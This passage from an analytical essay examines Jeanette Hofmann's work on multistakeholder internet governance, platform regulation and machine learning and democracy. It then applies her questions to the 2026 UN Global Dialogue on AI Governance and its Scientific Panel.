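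Either scheme would help a reformer more than Hofmann's argument does, because she is not trying to repair the institutions. But a grading scheme must assume that inclusion is worth measuring, and she examines where that assumption comes from. By her account, Malcolm's criteria would themselves be performative if organisers began designing meetings to score well on them.

### Back to São Paulo

Hofmann does not want people to abandon the multistakeholder approach. If politics needs fictions, another would replace it. She asks researchers to stop romanticizing the story, including the parts academics have contributed.

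Hofmann has also helped to write rules for multistakeholder governance. In 2014 participants at NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo, endorsed the multistakeholder approach as the general basis of internet governance. Hofmann co-chaired the executive committee of its successor, NETmundial+10, held in the same city in April 2024. After an online consultation, participants at the meeting worked on the text of a joint statement, which includes the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines. Under these guidelines, organisers should take account of unequal power among stakeholders and follow a series of practical steps, starting with defining the issue and identifying the people it affects.

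Her part in the guidelines is consistent with her earlier argument that multistakeholder governance exists only as far as people work at it, since they are an attempt to do that work better. Their attention to unequal power is also more realistic than ICANN's assurance that everyone is on an equal level. But she had criticised supporters of the approach for caring more about process than results, and the guidelines are mainly about process. An organiser who follows them may well run a fairer consultation, but would still need other evidence to find out whether it improved policy.

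## What does her work imply for platforms, algorithms and international AI governance?

In the late 2010s Hofmann shifted her attention from the global institutions of internet governance to the relationship between digital technology and democracy. She asked how citizens form opinions, organise and criticise those in power when they do much of this online. She still held that technical arrangements are political and could have turned out differently.

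### Neither cause nor effect

Hofmann (2019) argues in *Mediated democracy* that representative democracy has always depended on media, because millions of strangers cannot form a public without some technical means of reaching each other. She sees democracy and media as developing together, each making new forms of the other possible. She disputes the common belief that social media and algorithms are driving political change.

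Her model is *Imagined Communities* (1983), Benedict Anderson's book on the origins of nationalism. Newspapers required the printing press, but also literate readers, an interest in secular texts, a common written language and a capitalist market. Readers of the morning paper knew that thousands of others were reading it too, which helped strangers think of themselves as one nation. National politics then shaped how newspapers developed.

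Hofmann borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between medium and form. The medium is everything a technology could become, which nobody can fully know. A form is one version that people have built and can replace. She uses the distinction to draw attention to the alternatives that people abandoned.

Computer networks are her main example. By the 1990s, two designs were competing to become the global standard. Postal and telephone administrations planned a set of centrally run national networks, offering services that they would choose and charge for. The computer industry wanted a general-purpose network that would treat all applications equally. The administrations had political authority behind them and seemed likely to win, and even in the United States people regarded the internet as a stopgap. Hofmann attributes the internet's success to the period, when governments were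 ending telephone monopolies, hierarchies were losing their appeal, and enthusiasts saw the internet as a model for an economy without hierarchies. Users and academics also helped by reinterpreting one of the internet's engineering principles as a promise of individual freedom.

Hofmann reads the present in the same way. Party loyalty and voter turnout had been falling in Europe long before social media existed, and many citizens had moved from trusting their representatives to watching and criticising them. Social networks suit this kind of politics. People can take part with a click and see at once how many others have done so. Movements such as Fridays for Future have grown quickly with little formal organisation. Hofmann calls social networks a "training ground" for new forms of democratic agency. She adds that political engagement now depends on infrastructure that global corporations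 control, and that platforms earn money from the data this engagement produces.

The timing is good evidence that social media did not start the decline of parties. It does not rule out that social media accelerated the decline, and the idea of co-evolution offers no way to measure by how much. Regulators need such estimates because, before restricting a ranking system, they have to judge what would happen without it. Hofmann presented the article as a set of building blocks, not a finished model. She returned to the subject in *Digital democracy* (Berg and Hofmann, 2021), which examines four domains and concludes that the institutions and practices of democratic self-government are "constantly in flux".

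### A board for the large platforms

Hofmann also worked on what governments should do about platforms. She was co-speaker of a working group on digitalisation and democracy at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, until November 2020, and remained one of its nineteen members. The Leopoldina and two other academy organisations published the group's recommendations as *Digitalisation and Democracy* (2021). The recommendations are collective, so they can't each be taken as her personal opinion.

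The group focused mainly on curation, the selection and ranking of content. Commercial platforms generally leave this to algorithms that predict what will hold each user's attention, because attention brings in advertising revenue. The group thought that companies without a democratic mandate should not set the criteria for curation alone. It wanted the law to require at least the more influential platforms to submit their curation principles to an independent board with binding powers. The platforms would pay for the board, and its members would represent government, civic organisations and users. Anyone, including people who do not use the platform, could ask the board to review the criteria, and users could challenge individual decisions through a separate procedure. Facebook's existing Oversight Board had a narrower task, ruling on selected controversial cases.

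This would in effect be a multistakeholder body with a familiar problem, since the group did not explain how to choose the people who speak for users. A government could also use the seats for public authorities to influence what citizens read. But unlike the IGF, the board would have a law that obliges companies to follow its decisions.

Another recommendation makes up for a weakness in Hofmann's own approach. Citing her 2019 article, the group accepted that research can hardly describe the interplay of digitalisation and democracy in causal terms. It also complained that platforms were withholding data researchers needed, so it proposed that they open their databases to non-commercial research, with an independent body deciding on requests. Better data would at least narrow the range of plausible answers about what ranking systems do.

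The group also wanted to let organisations that support victims of online abuse go to court, and to give public broadcasters more freedom to publish online. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, Hofmann joined the media council of Deutschlandfunk, a national public radio broadcaster, in January 2026.

The Leopoldina statement discloses that Google was funding the Humboldt Institute, which Hofmann co-directs, with €1.5 million a year from 2011 to 2022, and that she belonged to a Facebook discussion board. These ties don't appear to have softened the statement's recommendations, since they would have restricted both companies. The ties are still relevant to anyone reading her work on platforms.

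### Three arguments about machine learning

In a 2024 chapter, Hofmann and the legal scholar Clara Iglesias Keller extended the argument to machine learning, a term they prefer to "artificial intelligence" because experts cannot agree on what "artificial intelligence" means. Many researchers on democracy treat the technology as a threat that could violate fundamental rights or replace democratic decisions. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller take these concerns seriously but think these researchers underestimate how far people can reshape both the technology and democracy. They argued that machine learning was far from mature and that democracies constantly renegotiate their rights and institutions. They made this case in three areas.

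The first is algorithmic bias. Developers decide what an algorithm should predict, which data to train it on and what to optimise, and other people can contest each of these choices. The Leopoldina group cites researchers who found racial discrimination in algorithms for detecting hate speech. A platform that relied on one could silence the people it wanted to protect. Better training data might reduce the problem, but somebody still has to make the political decision about what counts as a fair result. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller point out that human judgement is biased too, citing a study of Brazil's Supreme Court in which justices were more likely to disagree with rulings that a female colleague had reported.

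Automated decision-making raises the question of who can challenge a result. The academies' group observed that when a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the applicant wants to know why, while an expert checking for illegal discrimination needs different information about the software. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller note that the spread of such systems has led to new organisations, including AlgorithmWatch in Germany and AI Now in the United States, both founded in 2017. They see these groups as part of the democratic response because the groups turn a technical procedure into a public issue.

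The third area is what citizens can know about politics and about each other. Hofmann's 2019 article illustrates this by comparing platforms with newspapers. Newspaper readers shared a front page, but a platform's algorithms assemble a different selection for each user based on what that user and others have done before, so citizens can no longer assume that their neighbours have seen the same news. But users also help to produce these selections, and the technology doesn't require platforms to rank posts by how long they hold someone's attention.

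Hofmann and Iglesias Keller think that research on algorithms can itself be performative. Scholars who describe an algorithm as biased help define what people will accept as a fair one.

### Who gets to reshape it?

The concentration of AI development in a few companies is a serious problem for this argument, because a technology that its owner can easily change may be fixed for everyone else. The Leopoldina group described how this happens with platforms. A network becomes more useful as more people join, so the largest attract the most new users. People who leave cannot take their history of posts with them, and established companies have bought potential rivals, as Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp. AI has a further barrier, because few organisations can afford the computing power to train the most advanced models.

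Hofmann does address corporate power. She wrote in 2019 that the move of parties and movements onto platforms would probably change how political and commercial power is distributed. Her history of computer networks also suggests that dominant organizations can be defeated, as the postal administrations were despite looking unbeatable. But that example supports her less than it seems to, because telephone monopolies were public and national, so governments could end them by changing their own laws. Most countries have no such power over the companies that develop advanced AI, which are based elsewhere. The proposed platform board is a more practical answer because it would change who makes the decisions, but it too needs a legislature able and willing to impose it.

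The claim that AI is immature does not settle the matter either. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel warned in July 2026 that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Because AI is changing rapidly, little about it is final, but companies may also have moved on by the time the public has agreed on what it wants.

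### The Panel and the Global Dialogue

That panel is one of two bodies that the UN General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. Their annual report summarises existing research and must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The engineers who once ran the internet discovered that technical expertise could not settle political disputes, and the Panel's mandate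 reflects this limit from the start.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and "all relevant stakeholders" that lasts at most two days. Participants hear the Panel's report and discuss a set of themes, but the resolution gives them no power to make rules. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and write a summary.

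A United Nations transcript of the first Dialogue shows that speakers at the thematic sessions had to sign up in advance. Under the United Nations call for speakers, stakeholders also had to apply at the level of "senior representative or equivalent". Civil society had a speaker even in the governments' own segment, where Raman Jit Singh Chima, programme director of the civil society network APC, gave a keynote that the network later published (APC, 2026).

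The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. The Panel presented a report its members had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

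The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, observed four areas of "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the first as agreement that AI holds promise for development if people weigh its risks and countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills still affect which countries can develop and govern AI.

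The legal analysis found a sharper division in the statements delegations submitted. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. Access to AI was the theme on which, according to the analysis, governments might make commitments.

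The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. New co-chairs were already preparing it by November 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They also have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both bodies. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

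### Hofmann's three promises in Geneva

Hofmann asked whether ICANN and the IGF represent everyone affected, make global policy more democratic and produce better results than governments do alone. Applying these questions to the Global Dialogue extends her work, and the answers below are inferences, not her findings.

The United Nations advertises that "every country has a seat at the table". This is largely true, since most of the UN's 193 members came. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two small countries as co-chairs as an attempt to shift influence away from the Western governments that usually dominate such forums. People who use AI, or who lose a job or a loan because of it, have a weaker position because they depend on their government or on an organisation that can send somebody senior to Geneva. At ICANN, individual users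 at least nominate a director.

The resolution does not sort stakeholders into categories or reserve seats for them. This may spare the Dialogue the IGF's persistent arguments over where one group ends and another begins. But it also leaves the organisers to decide who is relevant, and an excluded group has no rule to appeal to.

The Dialogue does poorly by the democratic standards that Hofmann borrows from Robert Dahl. Nobody has a vote, and two appointed diplomats control the agenda, although the UN invited written submissions on the themes from companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. In the 2027 consultations, only governments will make the agreement, and they need only take other contributions into account. At ICANN, by contrast, governments advise a private board. However, the Dialogue's founders promised less than Dahl's standards require. They described the discussions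 as open, transparent and inclusive, but did not say the same of whatever governments later agree.

Control of the summary may matter more than it appears to. CADE lists the protection of human rights among the recurring themes, while the legal analysis shows that much of the membership had left human rights out of its statements. Both accounts can be right, but a diplomat who wants to claim agreement will quote the summary. Xinhua went further and reported that the Dialogue had called for an inclusive global system, although the Dialogue has no procedure for making collective calls. Such descriptions could become performative in Hofmann's sense if governments began to act as though they had already agreed.

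One meeting is not enough to judge the Dialogue's results. It faces a clearer test than the IGF did, because its co-chairs have to produce common understandings for a fixed occasion. A text that only repeats that AI is promising and that divides should close would add little. Commitments to fund computing power for poorer countries, with amounts and dates, would be harder to dismiss. The resolution provides no new money, so the UN must support both bodies from existing resources, and travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary donations.

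Civil society groups have reacted much as Hofmann would expect. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which several coalitions endorsed, identifies gaps in the first Dialogue and recommends ways to strengthen the second. Similarly, disappointed participants at ICANN demanded more multistakeholder governance. But these reactions only weakly support her theory, because an organisation that wants influence has little reason to leave after one meeting, whatever it believes about multistakeholder governance.

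### Where the internet is a poor guide

ICANN has power because the internet needs a single directory, and anyone who wants a working domain name has to accept its rules. An AI developer can train and release a model without joining any global registry, and can ignore the Dialogue with few consequences. Advanced computing power is the closest equivalent to a bottleneck, but its owners can keep it for themselves, whereas a directory is useful only if people share it.

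There is some pressure to coordinate AI rules. Companies that sell in many countries would like them to be compatible, and the resolution lists the interoperability of governance approaches among the Dialogue's topics. A post on EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a place to compare and perhaps connect the approaches of smaller clubs such as the G7 and the OECD. Conflicting AI laws are expensive for companies, but that is a weaker incentive to coordinate than the one behind the DNS, where conflicting directories would send users to different places under the same name.

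Governments also have more to lose in AI governance than they did in internet governance. The United States could give up its supervision of ICANN in 2016 without weakening its technology industry or its armed forces. A government that shows restraint in AI might lose an economic or military advantage over its rivals, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China, the two leading powers, as moving further apart. The Dialogue cannot even discuss the military side of this competition.

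The comparison with ICANN's history is weakest on how change might begin. No single party in AI could start a renegotiation by giving up a contract, as the US government did with ICANN. Hofmann's idea of reflexive coordination also applies where a shared routine has broken down, but rival AI developers have few shared routines.
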